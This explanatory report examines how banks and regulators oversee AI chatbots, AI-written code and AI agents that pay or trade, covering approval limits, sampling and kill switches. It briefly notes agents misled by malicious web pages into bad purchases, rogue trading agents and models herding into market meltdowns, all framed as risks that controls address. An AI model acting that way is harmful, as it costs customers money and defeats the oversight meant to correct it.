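Chatbot replies go unread partly for speed and partly because checking them would take so much staff time. An issuer has to answer a card payment in a fraction of a second, but a bank customer typing a question can wait half a minute, and staff in a live chat write every reply themselves. A bank could have an employee approve each chatbot reply, but it would then need almost as many staff as before and would save very little. NatWest's assistant, Cora, handled more than 11 million customer interactions in 2024, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. If an employee spent two minutes reading each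 one, that would take about 370,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 220 people.

### What replaces the reader

Companies can replace the employee with a series of checks, most of them automatic. Suppose the hypothetical bank customer asks her bank's chatbot that evening whether she will pay a fee for using her card abroad. A typical system might work like this:

1. The system classifies her question. If she had asked about a blocked topic, such as which shares to buy, she would get a fixed reply or a member of staff.
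2. It searches texts that the bank has approved, such as its list of fees, and gives the most relevant passages to the model.
3. The model writes a reply, under instructions to use only those passages.
4. A second program checks the reply before she sees it, for instance for figures that don't appear in the passages.
5. If the reply fails the check, or if she asks for a person, the system escalates the conversation to staff.

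A wrong answer can still reach a customer. Say the bank charges a 2.5% fee on its standard card and none on its travel card. The customer has the standard card, but the search finds the travel card's page, so the chatbot tells her there is no fee. The reply passes the automatic check because it matches an approved text, and she won't ask for a person because she got the answer she was hoping for.

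Testing before launch might catch this. Staff write questions with known answers, put them to the chatbot and check its replies. They need to ask each question several times, because a generative model can give different answers to the same question. They also need to repeat the tests whenever the model or the list of fees changes. But they will only find the mix-up if someone thinks to ask about both cards.

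After launch, staff can sample conversations, as banks can with closed money-laundering alerts. If the chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives this wrong answer in 1,000 of them, staff would have to read about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Sampling within topics could require much less reading. If 10,000 of the conversations were about fees abroad, reading 30 of those at random would give about the same chance.

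### Air Canada's wrong answer about fares

A mistake of this kind led to the best-known legal decision on chatbots, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The decision came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page stating that the airline gave no bereavement discount after travel.

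Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for that rate afterwards, so the call did not correct the mistake.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still didn't pay the refund.

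Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and that its contract terms ruled out the claim.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been negligent in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found all of this proved:

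- A chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site. Rivers called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission".
- Customers have no reason to think that one part of a website is less accurate than another, so they don't have to check the chatbot against a separate page.
- Air Canada never supplied the contract terms it relied on.

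Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt should have received about C$20 more, because the decision contains two arithmetic errors. The two fares it lists add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36, and he also overstated one of the discounted fares by C$10.

The case is famous, but its legal weight is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling also depends on negligence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers didn't have to decide how much testing would count as reasonable care.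 A company with good test records might have a better defence.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot was generative. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the reply may well have been a script someone at the airline wrote in advance. If so, restricting the chatbot to approved texts wouldn't have helped, because the approved text would have been wrong. An employee comparing the script with the airline's policy could have found the mistake before any customer saw it.

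### Commonwealth Bank and the meaning of "resolved"

Companies often measure a chatbot by the share of conversations it resolves without an employee. Moffatt's conversation could easily have counted as resolved, since the chatbot answered the question and Moffatt went on to book.

In late 2024, Commonwealth Bank of Australia launched Hey CommBank, which it called the country's first generative AI banking chatbot. By May 2026 the chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The bank's customer service platform, which it built with Microsoft, handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and message.

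These figures don't show how many answers were right, how many customers gave up, or how many phoned later about the same problem. They also don't show how much work remains for staff, because the conversations a chatbot can't resolve tend to be longer. Suppose 90 out of 100 conversations would each take an employee four minutes and the other ten would each take 15. A chatbot that handles all 90 shorter ones saves 360 of 510 minutes, or about 71% of the work, so a bank that cut 90% of its staff would soon have long queues.

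Commonwealth Bank has already overestimated the savings from an AI voice bot once. In 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of the bot, then reversed the decision and called the announcement an "error". The reversal followed protests and evidence that call volumes hadn't fallen as expected, according to IBTimes Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026).

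The bank's return to human service, which critics of automation often cite, didn't last long. Information Age, citing Bloomberg, reported in mid-2026 that hundreds of people who staffed the bank's online chat had lost their jobs as AI took over more of the work. They worked for Nutun, an outsourcing company in Johannesburg. The 2025 reversal shows that the bank planned cuts before it had evidence that the voice bot reduced calls, but it is weak evidence that chatbots can't replace most chat staff.

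### What supervisors mean by a human in the loop

Supervisors in Hong Kong and the UK have asked for a "human in the loop" when AI deals with customers, but they don't necessarily mean an employee who approves each reply.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises the city's banks. When it surveyed 28 of them in May 2024, the few that used generative AI for customer-facing work mostly had it draft replies and marketing material, according to the HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data* (2024). That August it sent banks a circular, the HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which set out four main expectations for customer-facing uses:

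- The bank clearly defines what the application is for, so that nobody uses it for anything else.
- In the early stage of deployment, people "retain control in the decision-making process" to make sure the output is accurate and not misleading.
- Also in the early stage, customers can opt out of generative AI and ask for human intervention, as far as practicable. If the bank can't offer an opt-out, it provides a way to request a review.
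- The bank tells customers that it uses generative AI, why, and what the limitations are.

A strict reading of the second point rules out a live chatbot, because a chatbot whose every reply needs approval is effectively a drafting tool. But the HKMA lists that point under validating the model, and the circular doesn't define "early stage". A bank could plausibly argue that thorough human testing and close monitoring in the first months are enough. More recent guidance from Hong Kong's securities regulator doesn't require approval of every output.

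The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, uses "human in the loop" even more loosely. It published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026 and updated it on 30 October, according to Legal 500. The March text tells businesses to have a human in the loop "actively checking" an agent's decisions. But in its examples, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers and any complaints, which this report calls sampling by a human on the loop.

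The CMA is stricter about responsibility. It holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company built the agent. If the business breaks consumer law, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate customers. Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for its chatbot would fail under this guidance, and the possible fine is a much stronger reason to test a chatbot than a C$812 award.

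The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. They include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA found that firms using AI safely generally had clear triggers for escalation. In one good example, a firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser (The Paypers (2026)). Poor practice included launching automated customer journeys without enough testing and excluding vulnerable customers by default.

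The FCA has also warned that manual review can create a "false sense of comfort" while the underlying problem remains, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). A firm that relies on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it is used, according to Mondaq (2026). For example, a bank whose staff correct the same wrong card fee every day should fix the chatbot's search.

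The HKMA is the most specific of the three about how an individual customer can reach a person. The UK guidance concentrates on whether the company finds and fixes faults, which protects later customers better than those who have already received a wrong answer.

### Vulnerable customers and disputes

Supporters of wider use point out that a chatbot answers at any hour, has no queue and costs little per conversation, although paying people to oversee it reduces the savings. For a question about opening hours or a lost PIN, a customer gains almost nothing from waiting for an employee. Participants in the FCA's research were interested in using AI to compare products and understand financial guidance, according to Mortgage Solutions' *FCA research finds there are important opportunities with AI* (2025).

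In the same research, however, few participants used the chatbot they were offered, and those who used it on a question-and-answer page were less likely to choose the right product. The FCA thought this was because of how the chatbot presented information, but the people who used it may already have been more confused.

The Lending Standards Board, which oversees voluntary standards for UK lenders, had 190 mystery shoppers try the webchats of ten financial firms, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025). Of those who used a chatbot, 59% found it unhelpful or very unhelpful, while 77% of those who chatted with staff found them helpful or very helpful.

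| Shoppers who felt that the service... | Chatbot | Live staff |
|---|---|---|
| understood their circumstances | 35% | 74% |
| picked up signs of financial difficulty | 57% | 73% |
| addressed signs of vulnerability | 31% | 50% |

Staff did better on every measure, but they too failed to address vulnerability in half of cases. The results are also from May 2025, when many webchats still relied on templates. Fully templated conversations accounted for 74% of the poor experiences, while 89% of the excellent ones allowed free-flowing dialogue. Generative chatbots also allow free-flowing dialogue, so the gap may well have narrowed since, although they can also make more kinds of mistakes because they can discuss more topics.

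Around half of UK adults show at least one characteristic of vulnerability, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026), so a bank that sent every vulnerable customer to a person would lose much of the benefit of its chatbot. The bank has to detect who needs help in a given conversation. Keywords can catch "I've lost my job" but may miss "things have been tight since March". A language model should catch more of these hints, but the FCA criticises firms that rely on one for this without proper testing. It has also criticised payments firms for relying too much on their staff's judgement.

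A bank's chatbot can hand a customer over to staff well, as a test described in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice* (Stevens, 2026) shows. In the test, run by the UK charity Money and Mental Health, a mystery shopper told the chatbot about a mental health problem that was affecting their spending. Within about a minute, the chatbot passed the shopper to an employee, who suggested a specialist team. The shopper didn't want to use the phone, so the employee transferred the chat to that team, and the shopper didn't have to repeat the story. This was a single test at a bank that had worked with the charity for years, so it doesn't show what customers usually get. Most of what Stevens praises is the work of the two employees after the handover.

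Disputes need a person for a different reason. The customer is challenging the company's own answer, and repeating it more politely doesn't help. The person also needs the power to change that answer. Moffatt dealt with Air Canada's employees for weeks, and one of them admitted the mistake, but Moffatt still had to go to a tribunal to get the money back. A company could let its chatbot grant small refunds alone, since a mistaken one costs little, and send any refusal that a customer contests to an employee with the authority to pay.

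## AI-written code and its review before release

A company can run AI-written code to see what it does before any customer depends on it, which it can't do with a chatbot's reply or a credit memo. Software teams also had a procedure for reviewing code long before generative AI, but engineers now submit far more code than their colleagues are used to reading.

### From generated code to a running system

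Suppose the hypothetical customer's bank charges a 2.5% fee on card purchases abroad and decides to drop it for purchases under €10. An engineer has an AI agent write the change, which typically goes through six steps:

1. The agent edits the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect line by line.
2. Automated tests run the new code on cases with known answers. A €100 purchase should incur a €2.50 fee and a €5 purchase none.
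3. Security scanners look for known weaknesses, such as a password stored in the code.
4. Another engineer reads the change and either asks for corrections or approves it. The team can then merge it, which means adding it to the main code.
5. The bank releases the new version to perhaps 1% of customers and watches for errors before extending it to everyone. This is a staged release.
6. If something goes wrong, the bank rolls back to the previous version.

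Suppose the agent leaves out the currency conversion. A purchase of 50 Czech koruna is worth about €2, but the code compares 50 with the limit of 10 and charges the fee. If every test uses euros, the code passes. The agent may have written those tests with the same misunderstanding. The second engineer could catch the mistake by asking what happens with other currencies. The staged release probably wouldn't reveal it, because few customers would notice a fee of five cents.

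Rolling back the code may take only minutes and stops new wrong fees, but the bank still has to find and refund those already charged. The fee error could affect every customer who makes a purchase in Prague, whereas an adviser's mistaken email misleads one client.

A faulty release can also disrupt a bank's services. On 16 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase customers across the US had trouble reaching their accounts and making payments for several hours. The bank blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the disruption to a software release from earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. There is no public evidence that AI wrote the faulty code.

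AI can put pressure on the release process by finding security flaws that companies have to fix quickly. A security executive says in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) that emergency fixes often go into core systems within hours, without the full testing cycle.

### One company doubles its output

The most detailed independent evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a mid-sized software company's records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

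It reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the human reviews were approvals without comment. The table converts these shares into numbers of changes, assuming they cover the same period as the growth in volume.

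| What people did | Out of 100 changes before | Out of 310 changes after |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| Did not review it | 11 | about 100 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, but almost 90% of the additional changes received either a silent approval or no human review. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed careful reading or a quick glance.

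The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, so quality didn't collapse. But the researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times, so the company still had more changes to undo.

He and colleagues caution that reverts don't capture every defect, outage or piece of code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI coding, with many new projects and no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools.

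### More code, but not much more finished software

Other studies also find that review slows down when AI speeds up code writing. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers produced 30% more code with AI and opened 23% more pull requests, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase in completed software.

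Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so neither can easily replace the other. With equal weights, the standard formula for output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both start at 1. If A grows without limit while H stays at 1, output rises by only 26%.

The equal weights are an assumption here for illustration, but the result is close to what the study measured. Agents produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, according to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), a vendor's blog post. Review is only one of the human tasks between writing and release, so the gap can't be attributed to review alone.

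LinearB, which sells software to development teams, looked at 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations and found that AI agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. Some of the delay may come from unclear responsibility. Engineers will usually remind a colleague to review their changes, but an agent's change may have no clear owner to do so.

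### How much code nobody reads

Researchers disagree about how much AI-written code people read in public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had only AI review. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, and the figures include changes that the projects never merged.

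Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written code. The highest figures for unread code may therefore reflect a short period when agents were new.

In 40.1% of cases, however, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had used the agent. The comparable share for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author makes more sense for a bank that wants a second person to check each change.

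Human reading of code fell at the software company but rose in public projects. The company's volume target may have given its staff a reason to approve code quickly, one that people running public projects didn't have.

People often improve what coding agents submit. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of those accepted, 45.1% needed changes first. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that share may be lower now.

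Research summarised in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 22.7% of the issues AI agents had introduced into code were still in the latest version of the projects. The researchers found these issues with static analysis, in which software examines code without running it. Not every such issue causes a failure.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, commissioned a survey of 200 US technology managers. In review, 94% rated AI-written code above human-written code, but 78% reported more incidents once it was running, according to *AI Coding*, an article in digital-magazin. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports that most teams often released AI-written code without checking it line by line.

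New Relic benefits if managers worry about failures after release. The survey also found that 82% of organisations had recently had a failure linked to AI-written code, but that figure is not very informative because AI writes most of the code at many of them. The high marks in review are more informative. Neat code can make a reviewer less careful, which is a form of automation bias.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

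In March 2026 many news outlets reported that Amazon had started requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says this is false.

Early that month, some customers of Amazon's website and app couldn't check out or see prices, which Amazon attributed to a software deployment. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the Financial Times then reported on an internal briefing note about a "trend of incidents" linked partly to AI-assisted changes. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated that claim.

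Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing note, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing admission.

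Amazon may have tightened its checks in a different way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced "controlled friction" in an internal document, as part of a 90-day programme, for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. This would be consistent with Amazon's denial if the extra checks covered every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

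The report of a senior sign-off rule is therefore disputed and can't serve as an established example of human review. In its own account of the incident, Amazon says its systems allowed one team's error to have a wider effect than it should have. A rule that covered only AI-written code wouldn't have caught this error, because the AI supplied advice, not code. Extra checks on any change that could affect many customers would have been more likely to catch it.

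### New York asks banks to consider human oversight

New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), addressed AI-written code in an advisory of 21 May 2026. The advisory is mainly about AI that helps attackers find security flaws. DFS sent it to the heads of information security at the firms it supervises, which include New York-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, insurers and licensed cryptocurrency companies.

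DFS wants these firms to confirm that they use secure programming practices. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), DFS says these practices "may include" extra tests and checks of AI-written code before release, including human oversight. The word "may" makes these checks optional, and the wording doesn't require an engineer to read every line. A firm could plausibly argue that people who design the tests and watch a staged release also provide oversight.

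The advisory creates no new rules, but DFS's cybersecurity regulation already requires written procedures for developing software securely, and Sidley notes that DFS has cited earlier letters of this kind in settlements with firms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) tells firms to expect questions about how they test, validate and oversee AI-written code before release. At the federal level, the OCC places AI coding tools in two risk tiers.

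### Whether AI can review the code instead

AI reviewers read a pull request and comment on possible faults, as a colleague would. Anthropic sells one called Code Review, which uses several agents at once and takes about 20 minutes on average. Before Anthropic adopted it, 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments, and now 54% do, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. Anthropic says its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

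These figures come from the seller, and they may undercount wrong comments because an engineer who ignores a doubtful comment may not mark it as wrong. They also don't measure how many faults the tool misses, which a company needs to know before it lets people stop reviewing the code. Anthropic itself leaves the decision to approve a change to a person.

Code Review costs $15 to $25 per pull request. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 44 pull requests each in April 2026, so reviewing them all at $20 each would cost about $890 per developer. The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code that month, so its bill would roughly double. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, though, a $20 review would pay for itself if it saved 12 minutes of that time.

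Independent evidence is less favourable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. This doesn't prove that AI review made the outcome worse, because people may not review pull requests they don't want. But the study also found that, of 98 rejected or abandoned pull requests reviewed only by AI, 60% were ones where at most 30% of the comments were useful. Anthropic's error rate could still be accurate for its own tool, since a comment can be correct but not worth reading.

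The best argument for relying more on AI reviewers comes from the software company, which moved much of its review to AI without a visible jump in reverts. But people still reviewed about two-thirds of changes, so its results don't show what would happen without human reviewers.

AI reviewers also may not know why a company wants a change. They could well spot the missing currency conversion in the card-fee example, but they might not know that the bank plans to abolish the fee next quarter. Julien Danjou, whose company sells tools for merging code, makes a similar point in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (2026) and suggests merging routine updates automatically if they pass their tests, while saving close human review for changes that alter what the software does or are hard to roll back. A bank could then merge a spelling correction in its app without a reviewer, but an engineer would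 still read the card-fee change because rolling back the code wouldn't refund customers.

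## AI agents that pay and trade

An AI agent that pays or trades turns generated text directly into a transaction. A bank can't always recover money the agent has sent, whereas it can roll back faulty code. A person therefore has to check the text before the transaction happens or limit beforehand what the agent can do.

### From a written line to a payment

A language model only produces text, but an agent can pay because the software around the model treats some of that text as commands. Suppose the bank customer asks an agent to renew her home insurance for €180. The model writes a line naming the action, payee and amount, and a program passes it to a payment service.

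If a model writes €1,800 instead of €180 in a draft email, the user can correct it before sending, but the same mistake in a payment command takes €1,800 from the user's account once the program runs it. A person who reviews the command before it runs is therefore also deciding whether to make the payment.

A payment command is in one respect easier to check than an email, because the amount and the payee are separate fields. A simple rule can block any payment over €200, but it can't check whether the policy covers her flat.

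The approval also has to apply only to the payment the person saw. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account, so the agent can't change the payment after it is approved. They are also applying the old accounting principle that nobody should be able to request, approve and carry out the same payment. An agent that can add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money breaks that principle.

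### How an agent buys a pair of shoes

Payment systems are built for a person buying on a trusted website. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a published design for purchases that an AI agent makes without a person clicking "buy". More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

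AP2 replaces the click with a mandate, which is permission given in advance for an agent to act within stated limits. The customer signs it cryptographically, so other parties can detect any later change. Based on AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a card purchase in her absence would work roughly like this:

1. She asks the agent for running shoes in size 39, for at most €120, from one of three shops.
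2. The agent drafts two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. A screen that the agent doesn't control shows her the limits, and she signs.
3. The agent searches the shops and chooses a €95 pair. The shop sends it a signed checkout, which fixes the item and the price.
4. The agent fills in the final details and signs them with its own digital key. Her mandates name that key, so another program can't use her permission.
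5. The credential provider, for instance a digital wallet that holds her card, checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the purchase against her limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout and requests authorisation.
7. The issuer runs its usual fraud and balance checks, and approves or declines.

She takes part only in the first two steps. She set the limits, but neither she nor anyone at the bank checks the €95 payment before it goes through, so the decision is fully automated.

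AP2 sensibly treats the agent as a potential attacker, because a language model can make mistakes and a malicious web page can mislead it. The screen in step 2 therefore can't use a language model, and the checks on the mandates have to run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time.

A worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets a $200 limit, a single permitted shop and a one-hour expiry. The agent signs a $199 card payment thirteen seconds after the mandate's timestamp. The payment passes because it is under the limit, whether or not the item was worth $199.

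The issuer isn't one of the five roles in AP2, but one company can play several roles, so an issuing bank could also be the credential provider. An issuer that never sees the mandate has only its usual evidence. It might decline a purchase because the shop is new to the customer and the payment arrives at 3 a.m., even though she had authorized that purchase.

EMVCo, the technical body behind chip card standards, has published a draft framework that proposes shared "Intent Services", where companies involved in a card payment could look up what the customer had authorised. EMVCo may later add a signal that an agent was involved. The draft was open for comment until 30 September 2026, so it is still far from a system that every issuer uses.

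### Approving limits instead of payments

AP2 also has a mode in which the customer reviews and approves the final checkout herself, which makes her the human in the loop. In the autonomous mode, she reviews the limits once, and the agent may then make one or more purchases.

Suppose she wants the agent to order groceries every week, for up to €100 a time.

| What she approves | Approvals a year | Most the agent can spend on one approval |
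|---|---|---|
| Each order | 52 | The amount she saw |
| Four weekly orders | 13 | €400 |
| A year of weekly orders | 1 | €5,200 |
| A year of weekly orders with a total budget of €3,000 | 1 | €3,000 |

Approving every order gives her the most control in theory, but by the thirtieth grocery list she will probably tap "approve" without reading it. Renewing the mandate every four weeks might get more of her attention, and a mistake could cost her €400 at most. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes a similar view in its framework for agents, which calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

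A total budget only works if someone tracks what the agent spends. Under AP2, whoever checks a payment has to add it to everything the agent has already spent under the same mandate. A shop can't do this alone because it doesn't see what the agent has bought elsewhere. EMVCo gives cumulative budgets as one reason for its shared record.

Whoever writes the limits also has to get the units right. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets it to 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low. The customer could catch this on the approval screen if the screen shows the limit the software will enforce.

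Google addresses invented or mistaken purchases by requiring signed proof of what the user wanted for each transaction, according to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This can stop a purchase that breaks the user's limits, but not a bad purchase within them. If a user asks for "a quiet hotel near the station" and signs a mandate for one night at up to €150, the agent can book a €149 room above a nightclub. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, but each needs a procedure that a computer can evaluate, which is hard to write for "quiet".

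The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee under instructions the customer had given beforehand. The payment used Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which records what she authorised so that the shop and others can verify it. A version for businesses, introduced in June 2026, lets a company set what its agents may buy and how much they may spend, and enforces those limits when an agent pays.

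Shops and banks also need to know whose agent they are dealing with. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International began work on a common way to identify agents, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*. Each company will keep its own approval and risk checks. Identifying agents helps keep out impostors but doesn't prevent a genuine agent from buying the wrong thing.

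### GoCardless tests agent payments from bank accounts

Agents can also pay directly from a bank account. In September 2026 the UK payment company GoCardless took what it calls the country's first agentic account-to-account payment, a recurring donation to the charity Trussell. It added one-off payments in October. GoCardless developed the checkout in the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, where firms test AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's support and oversight (GoCardless, 2026).

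A recurring donation is a cautious place to start because the charity is known in advance and the donor expects the payments to repeat. Direct debits work in much the same way, and people in the UK have used them for decades without approving every bill. An agent that also chooses the payee has much more room for error. GoCardless did not report the number of payments or mistakes, so the test shows that such payments are possible, but not how safe they are.

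GoCardless also commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,184 UK adults, carried out online on 19 and 20 November. In the previous three months, 24% had used an AI assistant to research a product and 7% had bought something because an assistant recommended it. In the next 12 months, 13% thought they were likely to let AI make a payment for them. The share was 20% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 7% among people over 55.

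The most common worry was fraud, hacking or stolen payment details (36%). Thirty-four percent thought the area wasn't regulated well enough yet, 32% wouldn't know who was responsible if something went wrong, and 30% wouldn't know whether they would get their money back. If an agent paid the wrong amount or the wrong business, 44% would hold the company that provides the agent responsible, while 22% would hold the payer responsible for giving permission.

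GoCardless sells an agent checkout and used the results to call for an "open trust framework", so it benefits if people see trust as the main obstacle. But YouGov weighted the sample to represent UK adults, and the 13% figure doesn't make the product look good. The survey measures what people expect to do, which may change quickly once a familiar shop or bank offers the service.

### Why banks automate trades but don't let AI choose them

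Large financial firms are cautious about letting AI decide what to trade. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 cited in the Chinese news report *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026).

Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* describes hedge funds that use more AI in research and operations. Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The traders have an obvious interest in that prediction, but it is consistent with the UK regulators' survey, in which few firms planned to let agents execute trades within a year.

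Computers have carried out trades for decades, but within limits that people set. Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 500,000 shares in a company. One large order would push up the price, so a program splits it into 1,000 orders of 500 shares and sends one about every 30 seconds over the trading day. Nobody approves the individual orders, but the manager has chosen the share and the quantity, and the program can't pay more than a fixed price or buy anything else. If it malfunctions, staff can shut it off and cancel the orders still waiting. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to do this.

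Some firms go further and let statistical models choose what to buy and sell, within a strategy that people have tested on past data. The Financial Times report is probably about newer AI, such as agents that could devise a strategy themselves, because a claim about every kind of model would be hard to reconcile with how quantitative funds work.

Jonathan Hall, who has served on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November 2026 that delegating to AI agents is an old problem, known in economics as the principal-agent problem. A principal is someone who lets another person, the agent, act for them without being able to see everything the agent does. A bank has this problem with its traders, because a trader who gets a bonus for profits may take risks the bank wouldn't want.

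Banks control human traders by capping the size of their positions, having other staff confirm their trades and watching for losses. All three controls work for AI agents too. Pay and punishment are harder to apply, since a model has no bonus to lose and can't be imprisoned. The people who deploy it can still lose their bonuses, which is a good reason to keep a named person responsible for each agent.

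Human traders often follow one another, but many copies of the same model could react to the same news in the same way within seconds. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned in June 2026 that this could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub to find which features of an agent's design cause herding. It is also considering whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI caused a meltdown.

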